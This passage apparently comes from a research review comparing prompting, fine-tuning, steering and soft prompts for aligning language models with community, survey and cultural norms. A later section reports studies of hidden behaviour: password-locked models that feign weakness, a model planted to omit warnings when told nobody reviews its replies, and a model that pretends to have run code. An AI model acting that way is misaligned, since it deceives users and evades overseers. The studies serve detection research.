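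*SLM-Mod* (Zhan, Goyal and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper by an overlapping team, tested the claim about unwritten norms more directly, because its prompts included each forum's written rules. The team took 10,000 comments from each of 15 Reddit forums; moderators had removed half of the comments. The models had to decide whether a comment was undesirable, given the rules and the comment before it. GPT-4o agreed with the moderators 65.8% of the time, compared with 72.5 to 77.9% for three open models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, fine-tuned with LoRA on 8,000 comments per forum. Adding two or four labelled comments to the prompt changed GPT-4o's accuracy by less than four points and sometimes lowered it.

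Training examples can show a model cases that a written rule doesn't list. On the forum r/changemyview, users award a "delta" to anyone who changes their mind, and the rules forbid misuse of deltas without listing every case. The training data included many removed comments that merely joked about deltas, and the fine-tuned models flagged similar comments in the test. Moderators had left those comments up, but Zhan and colleagues thought the models had applied the rule correctly and the moderators had missed them.

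The models again differed mostly in how readily they flagged comments. GPT-4o caught 44.7% of the removed comments, compared with 77.7% for the best fine-tuned model, but the prompted models' flags were usually more accurate. A release of GPT-4o from three months earlier had caught 55.7%. The model's knowledge of Reddit's norms is unlikely to have changed that much between releases, so a good part of the gap between prompted and fine-tuned models may come from how strict they are, which a few lines in a prompt might adjust.

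Unlike VASTU, *MoMoE* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) tested the same two small models with both prompting and fine-tuning. It also scored GPT-4o on the same moderation task. The figures are F1 scores out of 100.

| Forum | GPT-4o, prompted | Mistral-Nemo, prompted | Mistral-Nemo, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| r/AskHistorians | 38.2 | 8.3 | 76.9 |
| r/anime | 33.0 | 12.6 | 75.5 |
| r/AskReddit | 51.5 | 40.6 | 62.5 |
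| r/politics | 72.2 | 53.8 | 78.1 |
| r/changemyview | 74.9 | 55.4 | 91.8 |

GPT-4o came close to the fine-tuned model on r/politics, where moderators perhaps remove mostly abuse that any assistant would recognise. It was far behind on r/AskHistorians, where an ordinary friendly answer can break the rules by lacking depth. One would expect this pattern if training matters most for norms peculiar to a community. However, Mistral-Nemo must have flagged hardly anything to score 8.3, so here too training may have made it stricter as well as teaching it norms.

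Models trained on one forum often worked on others. Zhan and colleagues found that a Mistral model trained on r/politics judged r/IAmA with 75% accuracy. On all three forums they examined closely, the best model trained on another forum beat the best prompted model, though by only 0.1 points on r/movies. Picking the best of many such models after the test overstates their performance. For r/AskReddit, models trained on any of ten other forums beat two of the three models trained on its own comments. Similarity between two forums' rules or topics hardly predicted how well a model would transfer. The 2025 study combined models from seven forums and reached an F1 score of 72 on 30 forums that had supplied no training data.

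So these models learned a good deal about how Reddit moderators behave in general. This weakens the claim that every community needs its own fine-tuning, and a new forum with no history of votes or removals could benefit from such a model.

### Training on the spread of survey answers

For surveys, Suh and colleagues trained models on the share of a group that chose each answer. They drew their training set, SubPOP, from 53 Pew Research Center surveys and defined its 22 groups of Americans by traits such as education, party and religion. Training minimizes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the group's answers to the model's:

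KL(h‖m) = Σ h(a) · log( h(a) / m(a) )

Here h(a) is the share of the group that chose answer a, m(a) is the probability the model gives that answer, and the sum runs over all answers. In the gardening forum example, members split 50, 30 and 20%. The prompted model's prediction of 80, 15 and 5% has a divergence of 0.25, and the fine-tuned model's prediction has a divergence of about 0.006. The divergence grows without limit as the model's probability for an answer that some members gave approaches zero, so this kind of training makes a model less likely to neglect minority answers.

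Fine-tuning works much better when the model trains on the whole distribution of a group's answers than when it trains on only the most popular one. Llama-2-7B's average Wasserstein distance from the real answers was 0.106 after training on all the shares and 0.163 after training on only each group's most popular answers, which was hardly better than with a prompt.

Suh and colleagues tested the models on questions they had not trained on. About 500 came from OpinionQA, the collection of contentious Pew questions that Santurkar and colleagues had assembled, and 133 from the General Social Survey, which a different institution runs. The strongest model, Llama-3-70B, had these distances:

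| | OpinionQA | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Same probability for every answer | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Prompt with five retrieved examples | 0.166 | 0.182 |
| Best plain prompt | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| Fresh sample of the same respondents | 0.031 | 0.033 |

On OpinionQA, a uniform guess scores 0.178 and the human floor is 0.031, a gap of 0.147. The best prompt scores 0.138, which closes 27% of the gap, and fine-tuning scores 0.094, which closes 57%. On the General Social Survey, prompting closes 27% and fine-tuning closes 64%. Fine-tuning therefore closes about twice as much of the gap as prompting, even on surveys by another institution, but still leaves more than a third of it.

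The five retrieved examples made the prediction worse than naming the group alone did, but this is not strong evidence against retrieval because the two prompts also differed in how the model gave its answer. With the plain prompt, the researchers read off the model's probabilities for A, B, C and so on. With the examples, the model had to write out percentages in the JSON data format, and Suh and colleagues suspect that this contributed to the worse result. Small changes to the plain prompt also had large effects. Telling Llama-3-70B to answer as if it belonged to the group raised the distance from 0.138 to 0.209, which is worse than a uniform guess.

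The improvement carried over to groups outside the training data. No training example mentioned age. For four age groups, fine-tuned Llama-2-7B still closed an average of 45% of the gap between the plain prompt and the human floor, nearly as much as for the groups in the training data.

A model could achieve this just by getting better at predicting Americans in general, so Suh and colleagues checked whether the fine-tuned model responded to the name of the group. Among real people, groups with similar levels of education give similar answers. The fine-tuned model's predictions followed this pattern across six levels of education, though only two had appeared in training. The original model's predictions did not follow it at all. Training on some groups had therefore made the model better at using prompts that named other groups.

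More data would probably help. A quarter of the training set produced about three-quarters of the gain, but the distance kept falling as the rest was added. Suh and colleagues extrapolate that Mistral-7B would need about 25 times as much data to reduce the distance from 0.096 to 0.07, which is more than most communities could supply.

Huang, Li and Shao (2025), in *Distribution Shift Alignment Helps LLMs Simulate Survey Response Distributions*, tried the same training method on newer models and a different survey. On unfamiliar questions and populations from the World Values Survey, the training cut Qwen3-32B's average distance from 0.098 with a plain prompt to 0.067. A more elaborate prompt did not help. With prompting alone, Qwen3-32B did barely better than Qwen3-4B, a model one-eighth its size, so in this case size did not make up for a lack of training.

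Huang and colleagues also considered a pollster who already has a small sample of answers to the question of interest. Reporting the sample itself gave an average distance of 0.135 on another scale, while training a model on it gave 0.119 to 0.139, depending on the model. At best, this gain seems too small to justify using the model. A second stage of training reduced the distance to between 0.103 and 0.113. This stage pools many pairs of groups to estimate how answers shift when one trait changes, say from rural to urban, and then uses these shifts to correct the predictions for small groups. They did not test a prompt that contained the sample, a comparison that a defender of prompting would have wanted.

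Training can also correct a model's tendency to make a community look more united than it is. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, measure this by the probability that two answers drawn at random are the same. For the gardening forum's members, this probability is 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38. For the prompted model it is 0.665, which is 1.75 times as high. Before fine-tuning, this ratio was typically between 1.6 and 2.9 for three of the four small models they studied, across three large surveys. With enough training data, it came close to 1 for all four.

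They also prove that the difference between the two probabilities is at most the square root of the KL divergence. A model that reduces the loss in SubPOP far enough must therefore also reproduce the group's diversity. The converse doesn't hold, because a model can predict the right amount of disagreement and still assign the majority to the wrong answer.

### Subgroups within a country, and whole countries

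Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether training models on some of Singapore's subgroups helps them answer for others, in *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?* They told each model that it was a typical Singaporean with certain traits, such as being Chinese and Buddhist, and it had to give that subgroup's most common answer to each of 214 questions from the World Values Survey. They trained seven open models on 50 subgroups, defined by single traits or by combinations such as sex and religion, and tested them on 48 subgroups defined by new combinations, such as age and religion.

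The open models averaged 45.0% with the prompt alone and 62.4% after fine-tuning. GPT-4.1, which the researchers could only prompt, scored 57.4%, and five of the seven fine-tuned models scored higher. Gains from fine-tuning ranged from 3 points for Phi-4-mini to 36 for Sailor2-8B, a model built for South-East Asian languages.

The test asked about new subgroups but reused questions from training. For example, a model that had learned how Buddhists and how Chinese Singaporeans answered a question was then asked how Chinese Buddhists answered it. On 49 of the 214 questions, all subgroups had the same most common answer. Much of the gain may therefore come from learning how Singaporeans in general answer, which the prompted models could not learn from their prompts. When the models answered in prose instead of choosing a number, fine-tuning raised the rate at which a judge preferred their values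 to GPT-4.1's by only 2.2 points on average.

Tan and colleagues also report that training made the models less even-handed. Before training, the models represented young, male, Chinese and Christian Singaporeans best. Training narrowed the relative gap in accuracy between the best- and worst-served subgroups from 24% to 18%, but the relative gap widened from 28% to about 34% on a measure of how far wrong the answers were.

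Training lowered the average error for every subgroup defined by age and ethnicity. The highest fell from 0.313 to 0.215 and the lowest from 0.232 to 0.145, so the absolute gap between them narrowed slightly, from 0.081 to 0.070. The relative gap grew only because the errors had become smaller. But middle-aged and older Malays remained among the worst served, so a community can't assume that training will remove a model's bias against it.

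In *CultureRL*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model by scoring its responses instead of giving it answers to copy. They turned 62 questions from the World Values Survey into short statements of what people in each of nine countries believe. The model, Qwen2.5-3B, wrote several responses to a question, and GPT-4o-mini compared each one with the relevant statements. A response scored 1 if it supported a statement, −1 if it contradicted any, and 0 if it was unrelated or evasive. Training then made the higher-scoring responses more likely.

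For comparison, the researchers prompted the same model with similar survey statements, and also fine-tuned it on example answers. The table shows their results averaged over the nine countries. The last two rows use a separate model for each country.

| Method | World Values Survey, similarity (higher is better) | Hofstede's survey, distance (lower is better) | Moderation, F1 (higher is better) |
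|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 72.5 | 246 | 41.2 |
| Retrieved statements in the prompt | 75.1 | 269 | 31.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 75.9 | 164 | 42.7 |
| CultureRL | 79.5 | 120 | 48.3 |

On the World Values Survey, the prompting share is 77% when prompting is compared with supervised fine-tuning, but only 37% when it is compared with CultureRL. A low share may therefore require a good training method as well as a community with unwritten norms. The norms came from this survey, so the other two tests are more demanding, and the prompt made the model worse on both. However, the moderation test was rather unfair to prompting, because statements about work or religion are little help in spotting offensive language. A model with only 3 billion parameters is also a poor candidate for prompting, because larger models made better use of written norms in the experiment by Wang and colleagues.

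CultureRL is odd evidence for the view that norms have to be learned from examples because nobody can write them down. Its norms were short written statements, such as that adult children have a duty to care for their parents. The small model needed training to act on these norms, but its teacher, GPT-4o-mini, judged responses with only the statements in its prompt. On a sample of 101 responses, GPT-4o-mini agreed with human labels 81% of the time.

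## The case for using prompts and training together

A third position is that prompting and training do different jobs, as they did in CultureRL. On this view, a prompt specifies which values matter for the question at hand, while training changes how strongly the model acts on them. If so, combining training with a good prompt should work better than using either alone.

Many fine-tuned models already combine prompts and training. Suh and colleagues' survey models, for example, are given a description of the group before every question. Measuring how much each method contributes requires testing the same model with only the prompt, with only the training, and with both. Poole and Jahanbakhsh did this in their experiment on individual value profiles.

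### Adding trained modules to a prompt

The profiles came from a representative sample of 959 Americans. Many of these people had similar priorities, so the researchers kept 152 profiles that differed as much as possible, eight for each of the 19 values. They had language models write dilemmas that set two values against each other, and kept the 1,501 that passed a check by other models. In one, someone who has won a six-month residency to produce a series on street vendors also has three older neighbors who rely on them for medication and a sister who needs help with newborn twins. The researchers used most of the dilemmas for training data and 132 others for the test.

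For each dilemma, a language model rates the relevance of every value as 0, 0.5 or 1. The program multiplies this rating by the value's importance to the person, measured relative to that person's average, and selects the two values with the highest products. A value with an importance of 1.0 and a relevance of 0.5 (product 0.5) therefore ranks below one with an importance of 0.6 and a relevance of 1 (product 0.6).

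The prompt names and defines the two selected values, and tells the model to put them ahead of up to two relevant values that the person ranks low. The steering and LoRA conditions used the directions and trained modules for the same two values. GPT-4o-mini then rated the values in the advice, and GPT-4o scored its logic from 1 to 5. Llama-3.1-8B had these results:

| Condition | Rank correlation with the person's values | Logic |
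|---|---|---|
| Default | 0.131 | 4.00 |
| Full profile in the prompt | 0.292 | 3.64 |
| Two selected values in the prompt | 0.372 | 3.81 |
| Steering alone | 0.336 | 3.46 |
| LoRA alone | 0.377 | 3.70 |
| Steering plus selected-value prompt | 0.478 | 3.16 |
| LoRA plus selected-value prompt | 0.522 | 3.41 |

The selected-value prompt alone gains 0.241, which is 98% of the 0.246 gained by LoRA alone, but only 62% of the 0.391 gained by using both. A developer therefore has little reason to choose training over prompting, but one who can use both would miss more than a third of the available gain by using only the prompt. The combined gain is about 80% of the sum of the two separate gains (0.487).

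Training also added most for people whose priorities the default advice served badly. Among people who put wealth first, the correlation was −0.04 by default, 0.26 with the prompt, and 0.48 with the prompt and LoRA together. Among those who put universal concern for others first, the corresponding figures were 0.23, 0.43 and 0.54.

These results support combining the methods, but they don't quite confirm the proposed division of labor. The researchers chose the LoRA modules separately for every dilemma, so the choice of modules already specified which values applied. Both methods pushed the model towards the same two values, and adding the second method still helped. A cleaner test would train one model to act more strongly on whatever values its prompt names.

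The 62% share also depends heavily on the model. When Poole and Jahanbakhsh repeated the experiment on Qwen3-8B, the selected-value prompt raised the correlation from 0.096 to 0.541. LoRA alone raised it to only 0.249, and the two together raised it to 0.593, so the prompt alone produced 90% of the combined gain. Adding steering to the prompt barely changed the correlation (0.543), though they had not tuned the steering for Qwen as carefully as for Llama. They suggest that Qwen may respond better to explicit instructions, which would leave less for training to add. If so, the combination may offer less with newer models, which generally follow instructions better.

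### What the extra gain is worth

Both GPT-4o and human raters scored the advice as less logical when LoRA was combined with the prompt, but the human scores fell less. When 52 people scored a sample of the advice, their average fell from 4.10 for the default to 3.88 for the combination, while GPT-4o's average for the same sample fell from 3.97 to 3.41. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that GPT-4o was partly penalising the values themselves. Even with the prompt alone, GPT-4o gave lower scores to advice that served personal values such as power than to advice that served social ones. The human scores are not very reliable either, since people hardly agreed on how logical the same answer was (a weighted kappa of 0.10).

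The gain in value alignment is more doubtful. Human readers saw only a small effect from the selected-value prompt (0.19 points on the six-point scale), and none rated the values in the combination's advice, so the only evidence that the combination beats the prompt is a language model's ratings. A higher rank correlation also may not change the recommendation. In the residency dilemma, the model by default advised one person who valued achievement and independence to stay at home. With the prompt, steering or LoRA, alone or combined, it recommended going.

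Training may also have had an advantage that it would lose in practice, because the same procedure produced the training and test dilemmas. People rarely bring such dilemmas to chatbots. In a sample of 10,000 opening requests from real conversations, the researchers found 92 that asked for personal advice, and 23 of those involved a clear conflict between values.

### Behaviors that suit a prompt and behaviors that suit steering

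If prompts and changes inside the model have different effects, they should succeed with different behaviors. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, examined this with 50 behaviors. They either gave Llama-3.1-8B a prompt describing who it was or steered it with a direction computed from 200 examples of the behavior and its opposite. GPT-4.1 scored the responses out of 100 for how strongly they showed the behavior.

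| Kind of behavior | Prompting | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 87.9 | 90.8 |
| Misaligned behavior, such as deception | 69.4 | 71.3 |
| Persona archetypes, such as a vegan advocate | 88.7 | 67.1 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 89.1 | 51.4 |

Results for the fifth kind, style and format, varied widely. Steering worked for double spacing, but for capital letters it often did worse than prompting. Bas and Novak list fine-tuning as a third method but report no scores for it, so we can't tell from their comparison which behaviors fine-tuning suits best.

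They conclude that steering can strengthen a disposition the model already has but can't supply the knowledge needed to play a particular person. Most communities probably resemble the archetypes more than the personality traits. To write like a member of r/2007scape, a model needs to know the game's jargon and be inclined to joke, and a prompt is better than steering at calling up that knowledge.

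Even for personality, where steering had a small lead, its responses were much less relevant and coherent than those from prompting. Averaged over all behaviors, steering scored 44 for relevance to the question and 49 for coherence, compared with about 80 and about 88 for prompting. These averages may include settings that were too strong, since steering too strongly also weakened the trait itself.

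Later studies disagree about whether better steering can match prompting. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) finds that prompting works better overall and that steering can match or beat it only for the most coarsely defined behaviors. But *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) reports a method that imitates the effect of a prompt inside the model by varying how strongly it steers from one activation to the next. With the best version of this method, all three models tested expressed traits better than they did with prompting, though the simplest version could not reproduce every kind of instruction.

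### Soft prompts and training a model to heed its prompt

Soft prompting falls between prompting and fine-tuning. Before a model processes a prompt, it converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers. A soft prompt is a short series of trained vectors placed in front of these, and the trained vectors need not correspond to any words. The model's weights stay fixed, so a platform could use the same model for every community and store a small soft prompt for each. But training a soft prompt requires access to the model's internals, and community members can't read or correct it as they could a written prompt.

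Masoud, Ferianc and colleagues (2025), in *Cultural Alignment in Large Language Models Using Soft Prompt Tuning*, trained soft prompts of ten vectors for Saudi Arabia, the United States, China and India, aiming to make four small models match each country's scores on Hofstede's six cultural dimensions. A model's scores can be calculated only after it has answered the whole survey, so there is no separate error for each answer that ordinary training could use. The researchers instead used an evolutionary search, which repeatedly altered and recombined seven candidate soft prompts and kept the most successful.

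The error fell in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and country, including a drop from 21.9 to 2.9 for Llama-3.1-8B and the United States. The researchers measured the error on the same questions they used for the search, so these results show how well the search fitted the survey. On the World Values Survey, which the search had not used, an ordinary prompt with handwritten cultural examples had a lower error than the soft prompt in 9 of the 16 cases, including all four for Saudi Arabia. The extra optimisation may not be worth it where someone can write good examples.

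*Whispers of Many Shores* (Feng, Chan and colleagues, 2025) used soft prompts to create a set of cultural "experts" and reports that its alignment score rose from 0.208 to 0.820. This score is the proportion of the chosen experts that belong to a relevant region. It doesn't measure whether people from that region would agree with the answers.

CultureSPA comes closer to the cleaner test of what prompting and training each contribute, because it trains a model to respond more strongly to a country named in its prompt. In *Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models* (Xu, Leng and colleagues, 2025), Llama-3-8B wrote about 13,000 new questions modelled on 260 from the World Values Survey. It answered each one first with no country named and then as a person from each of 18 countries. The researchers kept the question and the new answer wherever naming the country changed the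 answer, which produced 62,127 examples. They then trained the model on these examples with LoRA, still naming the country in the prompt. The method needed no survey responses from real people because the model generated the training answers.

The scores below run up to 100 and measure closeness to each country's most popular answers.

| Prompt | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| No country named | 62.29 | – |
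| Country named | 66.22 | 67.29 |
| Country named, with an instruction to consider how it relates to other cultures | 67.50 | 67.77 |
| The same, plus five similar survey questions with the country's real answers | 67.66 | 69.11 |

Naming the country in the prompt raised Llama's score by 3.93 points, and training added another 1.07. When the prompt included the instruction to consider other cultures, training added only 0.27, so the better prompt had already achieved most of what training could offer. But training added 1.45 points when the prompt also contained real answers, perhaps because the trained model made better use of them. With only the country named, the same kind of training raised Mistral-7B's score from 61.7 to 65.6, a much larger gain than Llama's.

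Xu and colleagues also trained Llama on answers that had stayed the same when the prompt named a country. This made the fit with Asian and African countries significantly worse, so the benefit came from training on answers that changed with the country, not from extra survey questions alone. Training one model on all 18 countries worked slightly better than training a separate model for each (67.29 against 66.75), which is consistent with the model learning to use its prompt.

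*ACE-Align* (2026) also supports combining prompts and training. It trains models with LoRA on cultural values and tests them with prompts that describe a person at several levels of detail. Training improved the average score at every level for both Qwen3-8B and the larger Llama-3.1-70B, so neither a more detailed prompt nor a larger model made training redundant.

### Combinations that do worse than a prompt

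A combined system can also perform worse than a simple prompt. *Modular Pluralism* (2024) introduced an early and influential design in which a general model draws on comments from small community models. It fine-tuned six copies of Mistral-7B on news and social media posts from the political left, centre and right, and each copy comments on the user's question. To cover a range of views, the general model summarises all the comments. To represent one perspective, it picks the comment that fits best. To predict how a population would answer, it answers once per comment, and the system averages the results, weighted by the size of each group.

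This design lets a developer add a community by training one small model, even if the general model is closed. In the original tests, ChatGPT picked a group's most common answer on OpinionQA 56.4% of the time with the community models, compared with 53.1% without them and 48.9% with a prompt that encouraged pluralism.

The advantage did not carry over to health questions. *VITAL* (Shetty, Beheshti and colleagues, 2025) measured what share of the values at stake in a situation, such as refusing a vaccine, appeared in a model's response. All eight assistants covered more of the values with a plain instruction to be pluralistic than with the community models. ChatGPT covered 32.2% with the instruction, 26.7% by default and 18.1% with the community models. Shetty and colleagues found that the community models' comments left out relevant points, which is unsurprising given that those models were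 trained on political data.

Better prompts have since outperformed Modular Pluralism on its own datasets. *VISPA* (Zheng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) compared it with Ethos, which prompts a single model to play several people. With Llama-2-13B as the general model, Ethos covered 30.0% of the relevant values and Modular Pluralism 22.2%. Ethos was also better at representing a requested perspective and at predicting the spread of answers. *VISPA*'s own method, which steers a model towards one relevant value at a time, roughly matched Ethos on the first two tasks and was better at predicting the spread of answers.

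Retrieval and fine-tuning can also interfere with each other. In *Fast and Accurate*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) adapted models to individual users for tasks such as tagging films and writing titles for academic papers, and measured how similar in meaning the items in each user's history were. For users whose items were very different in meaning, retrieval alone worked better than retrieval combined with fine-tuning on the whole history. For users whose items were similar, fine-tuning alone was no worse than retrieval.

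Yang and colleagues therefore divided each history between the two methods. They fine-tuned the model on the typical items and left the unusual ones in the retrieval store, which the system searched only when a request fell outside the typical range. This produced the best results across users and cut response times by 14 to 47% compared with the best-performing alternative. The tasks concerned personal tastes and habits more than values, but the same division might suit a forum. Its moderators could train a model on members' everyday judgments and use retrieval for cases such as a dispute over a rule that rarely comes up.

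## Whether fine-tuning teaches norms or draws out what the model already knows

A model that judges a forum's comments more accurately after fine-tuning may have learned the members' tastes from the training examples, or it may have absorbed them in pretraining and needed fine-tuning only to apply them. If the model already had this knowledge, a better prompt might work as well as fine-tuning. Otherwise, somebody has to supply the information through training or a longer prompt.

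Both explanations predict a better score, so the score can't tell them apart. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, suggest asking whether the model could already produce the better answers in a realistic number of attempts. Training often just makes such answers more frequent. For training that rewards good answers but keeps the model close to its starting point, the effect on any two answers a and b is

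log( q(a) / q(b) ) = log( p(a) / p(b) ) + ( R(a) − R(b) ) / β

Here p is the probability of an answer before training, q is its probability afterwards, R is its reward, and β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its original behaviour. Suppose a model replying on r/2007scape writes an in-joke once in 100 attempts and a polite explanation the other 99 times. If the joke's reward is one point higher and β is 0.2, the logarithm of the odds rises from −4.6 to 0.4, and the joke appears in 60% of replies. Members would notice the change, though the model has learned no new jokes. With half the difference in reward, the joke would appear in only 11% of replies, so a modest change in training can look as if the model has suddenly gained a new skill.

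Training can also teach a model something new if the examples contain answers it would almost never have written. Li and Liu's position paper offers no fixed procedure for measuring what a model can produce, so it helps to look at models whose abilities researchers knew in advance.

### Abilities hidden on purpose

An elicitation gap is hard to measure because nobody knows everything an ordinary model can do. A 2024 study, *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, avoided this problem by hiding known abilities. The researchers trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. Then they tried to recover the abilities without the password. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations often recovered an ability in full. Training on one locked ability could also unlock others, including some with a different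 password.

*The Elicitation Game* (2025) hid models' abilities more firmly with circuit-breaking, a kind of training that disrupts the internal activations behind an unwanted output. Prompting still recovered the hidden knowledge in multiple-choice tests, but activation steering did not. In code-writing tasks, only fine-tuning recovered the circuit-broken models' ability.

The coding result shows that a failed prompt is poor evidence of missing knowledge, so GPT-4o's weak performance on VASTU doesn't prove that it never learned what members of those forums like. But judging whether a comment was popular is more like answering a multiple-choice question than writing code, and prompts did work on multiple-choice questions. If GPT-4o knew the forums in detail, one of the four prompts that Goyal and colleagues tried should arguably have drawn out more of that knowledge. Neither inference is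 strong, because those experiments tested abilities that had been deliberately hidden, and nobody deliberately hid GPT-4o's knowledge of forums such as r/2007scape.

### From abilities to values

Some value specialization is an ordinary ability, such as predicting which comment a forum upvoted or how a group answered a survey. These predictions have right answers, so the studies of hidden abilities should apply to them fairly directly. The studies apply less clearly to acting on a community's values unprompted, which depends on a model's tendencies as well as its abilities.

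Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, reasoned that a model that already behaves in a certain way in rare circumstances should need less training to behave that way everywhere. To test this, they built five models with known flaws. One failed to mention obvious dangers, but only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review its replies. Ten kinds of adversarial prompt elicited the flawed behaviour no more often in these models than in controls without the flaws. The researchers then trained each model on 450 blatant examples of its flaw, updating only a random 5% of the parameters. Afterwards, all five showed their flaws more strongly than their controls did.

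The method also worked on a tendency closer to a value. A version of Qwen3-14B with a hidden concern for animal welfare learned to steer people towards vegan food more readily than the ordinary model did. The method worked on a flaw that nobody had planted, too: Qwen3.6-35B sometimes pretends to have run code. When Kane and colleagues trained 5% of the weights in a LoRA adapter, the model reached 64% of the level of pretence that training the whole adapter produced. The figure was 0% for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, which an extensive search had never found in this model.

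When the researchers trained all the weights, these differences largely disappeared, because the models learned whatever behavior the examples contained. Most fine-tuning studies of community norms are therefore hard to interpret. These studies trained whole adapters, so one would expect them to succeed whether or not the model had already learned the norms.

Kane and colleagues did not test any community's norms, and most of the behaviors they did test were simpler than such norms. Leaving out a warning is much the same behavior in every conversation, whereas r/AskHistorians may reward one long answer and reject another. Their results make it plausible that a model can have dormant values, but not that it has a particular forum's values.

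### How much information an adaptation adds

Another approach is to measure how much information training adds to a model. If a tiny change produces most of the gain, the change can't have contained most of the knowledge. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025) tests this by training only a small random subset of each model's parameters. Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the performance gap between a pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, while recovering 95% took thousands or tens of thousands. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters take up 200 bytes, about as much as a long sentence.

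*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* compares prompting and training by the length of the shortest program that brings a model to a given score, not counting the model itself. The program may contain a prompt, training examples or trained weights, all compressed. If a short program is enough, most of what the task requires must already be in the model. No method can guarantee finding the shortest program, so every measured length is an upper limit on the true minimum.

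On a test of school mathematics, the three pretrained models in the study scored between 2.6% and 29.6% unaided. The largest, Olmo3-32B, scored 72.2% with a program of 4,358 bits (545 bytes) and 78.4% with one of about 150 kilobytes, the size of a small image file. Gaining the last few points can require a much larger program. The score of a smaller model, SmolLM3, stopped rising only when the program reached about 6 gigabytes.

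Neither study tested values. The few-parameter experiments tested capabilities, and the task-complexity experiments covered mathematics, translation and following instructions. Forum norms may not behave like arithmetic. School arithmetic appears many times in pretraining text and its rules never change, but a small forum's tastes may appear in only a few thousand comments and may change from year to year.

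After post-training, programs longer than about a kilobyte hardly improved the models' scores. This may be partly because the developers had included practice material for the mathematics and instruction tests in post-training. They are unlikely to have done the same for r/2007scape, so a short prompt may not be enough to adapt a post-trained assistant to that community.

Even if a forum's norms fit into a few kilobytes, a model may still need training, rather than just a prompt, to make good use of them. Prompts gave the best results only among the shortest programs. Training the model on a small set of examples worked better at intermediate lengths, and the longest programs on the frontier all contained trained weights.

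### Naming a community and knowing what it likes

CommunityBench, the Reddit benchmark by Lin and Wei, tests models' knowledge of communities more directly. It contains 12,149 questions from 6,919 communities. In one task, the model is given a discussion, several answers and how the community's support was divided among them, and must choose the community profile that fits. In another, it is given the profile and must pick the community's preferred answer from an average of four.

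| Model | Identifies the community | Picks its preferred answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 84.3% | 38.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 82.3% | 40.3% |
| Grok-4 | 82.2% | 37.3% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 77.0% | 34.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 39.1% | 35.7% |

Identifying a community seems to help a model very little in predicting which answers the community prefers. GPT-4o identified the community more than twice as often as Qwen3-8B but was only three points better at picking the preferred answer. All 17 models picked the preferred answer about 30 to 40% of the time.

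Lin and Wei checked what the identification task measures by removing the information about how support was divided. GPT-4o kept 92% of its accuracy and still identified the community about 78% of the time, while DeepSeek-V3 kept 94%. Both models must have relied mainly on the subject and wording of the discussion, much as somebody who has never visited r/2007scape can guess that a thread about game strategy comes from a gaming forum.

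The low scores for preferred answers are harder to interpret. They are above the 25% or so expected from guessing, so the models have some information about members' preferences. But Lin and Wei report no human score, and votes are a noisy measure of what members like, so it is unclear how much better a well-informed model could do.

Some of what the models lacked was probably information. Accuracy rose for every model as the prompt described the community more fully, from basic facts about the forum to a written summary to raw past conversations. This supports the view that a longer prompt can supply what pretraining did not. (If the past conversations overlapped with the test questions, copying would explain part of the gain.)

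Accuracy was also lower for communities with fewer subscribers. We would expect this if models learn norms in pretraining, because small communities produce less text to learn from. But in a small community a handful of votes can decide which answer counts as correct, so the labels are less reliable and even a model that captured members' preferences perfectly would score lower.

Lin and Wei also compared how well training and adding text to the prompt work on a different task, predicting how individuals answered surveys. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on the communities' preferences. For comparison, they prompted the model with past statements sampled from people with the same demographic traits as the respondent. The fine-tuned model did better on most topics, but the sampled statements did better on social inequality, and combining the two gave middling results. The two methods used different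 data, so this comparison can't show which makes better use of the same information.

### Giving both methods the same examples

If the prompt and the training set contain the same examples, both methods give the model the same information about the community. Any difference in the results must then come from how the model uses the examples.

*Group Preference Optimization* (2023) contains an early comparison of prompting and fine-tuning for matching a group's opinions. Alpaca-7B received 15 survey questions with a group's answers, and Llama-2-13B received 20. With these examples in the prompt, the models matched the opinions of American groups worse than with no examples. Fine-tuning on the same examples brought them closer than any of the prompts did.

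Twenty answers contain little information about a group, so the training may have drawn out knowledge that the prompt did not. But the paper suggests that the prompt's unusual format caused the decline, in which case training may only have avoided a confusing prompt. On Nigerian opinions, with more examples, prompting did improve before levelling off, while fine-tuning improved slowly.

The two methods that did best on the American surveys were first trained on data from other groups. The paper's own method, which ranked first, trained a small additional network to predict a new group's answers from a few examples, while the runner-up trained the language model itself to do so. Training may therefore help partly by teaching a general skill at using examples, which doesn't require much data from the new group.

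In experiments on other subjects, prompting tends to do well with few examples and training with many. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) reports that a very small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, was 88 to 89% accurate with 16 examples, whether they were in the prompt or in the training set. In *Unveiling the Learning Mind of Language Models* (2025), three examples in the prompt worked as well as training on 5,000. With more data, training kept improving, but prompting got worse, especially beyond 900 examples, where it declined sharply.

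*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* compared prompting with fine-tuning on the same sets of 3 to 4,000 examples. With good examples, the two performed about equally well on the first question of a conversation, but fine-tuning was clearly better on the follow-up. Prompting improved little beyond 10 to 30 examples. The paper contrasts this with classification, where many examples in the prompt do help, so they may also help with judging forum comments, which is a classification task.

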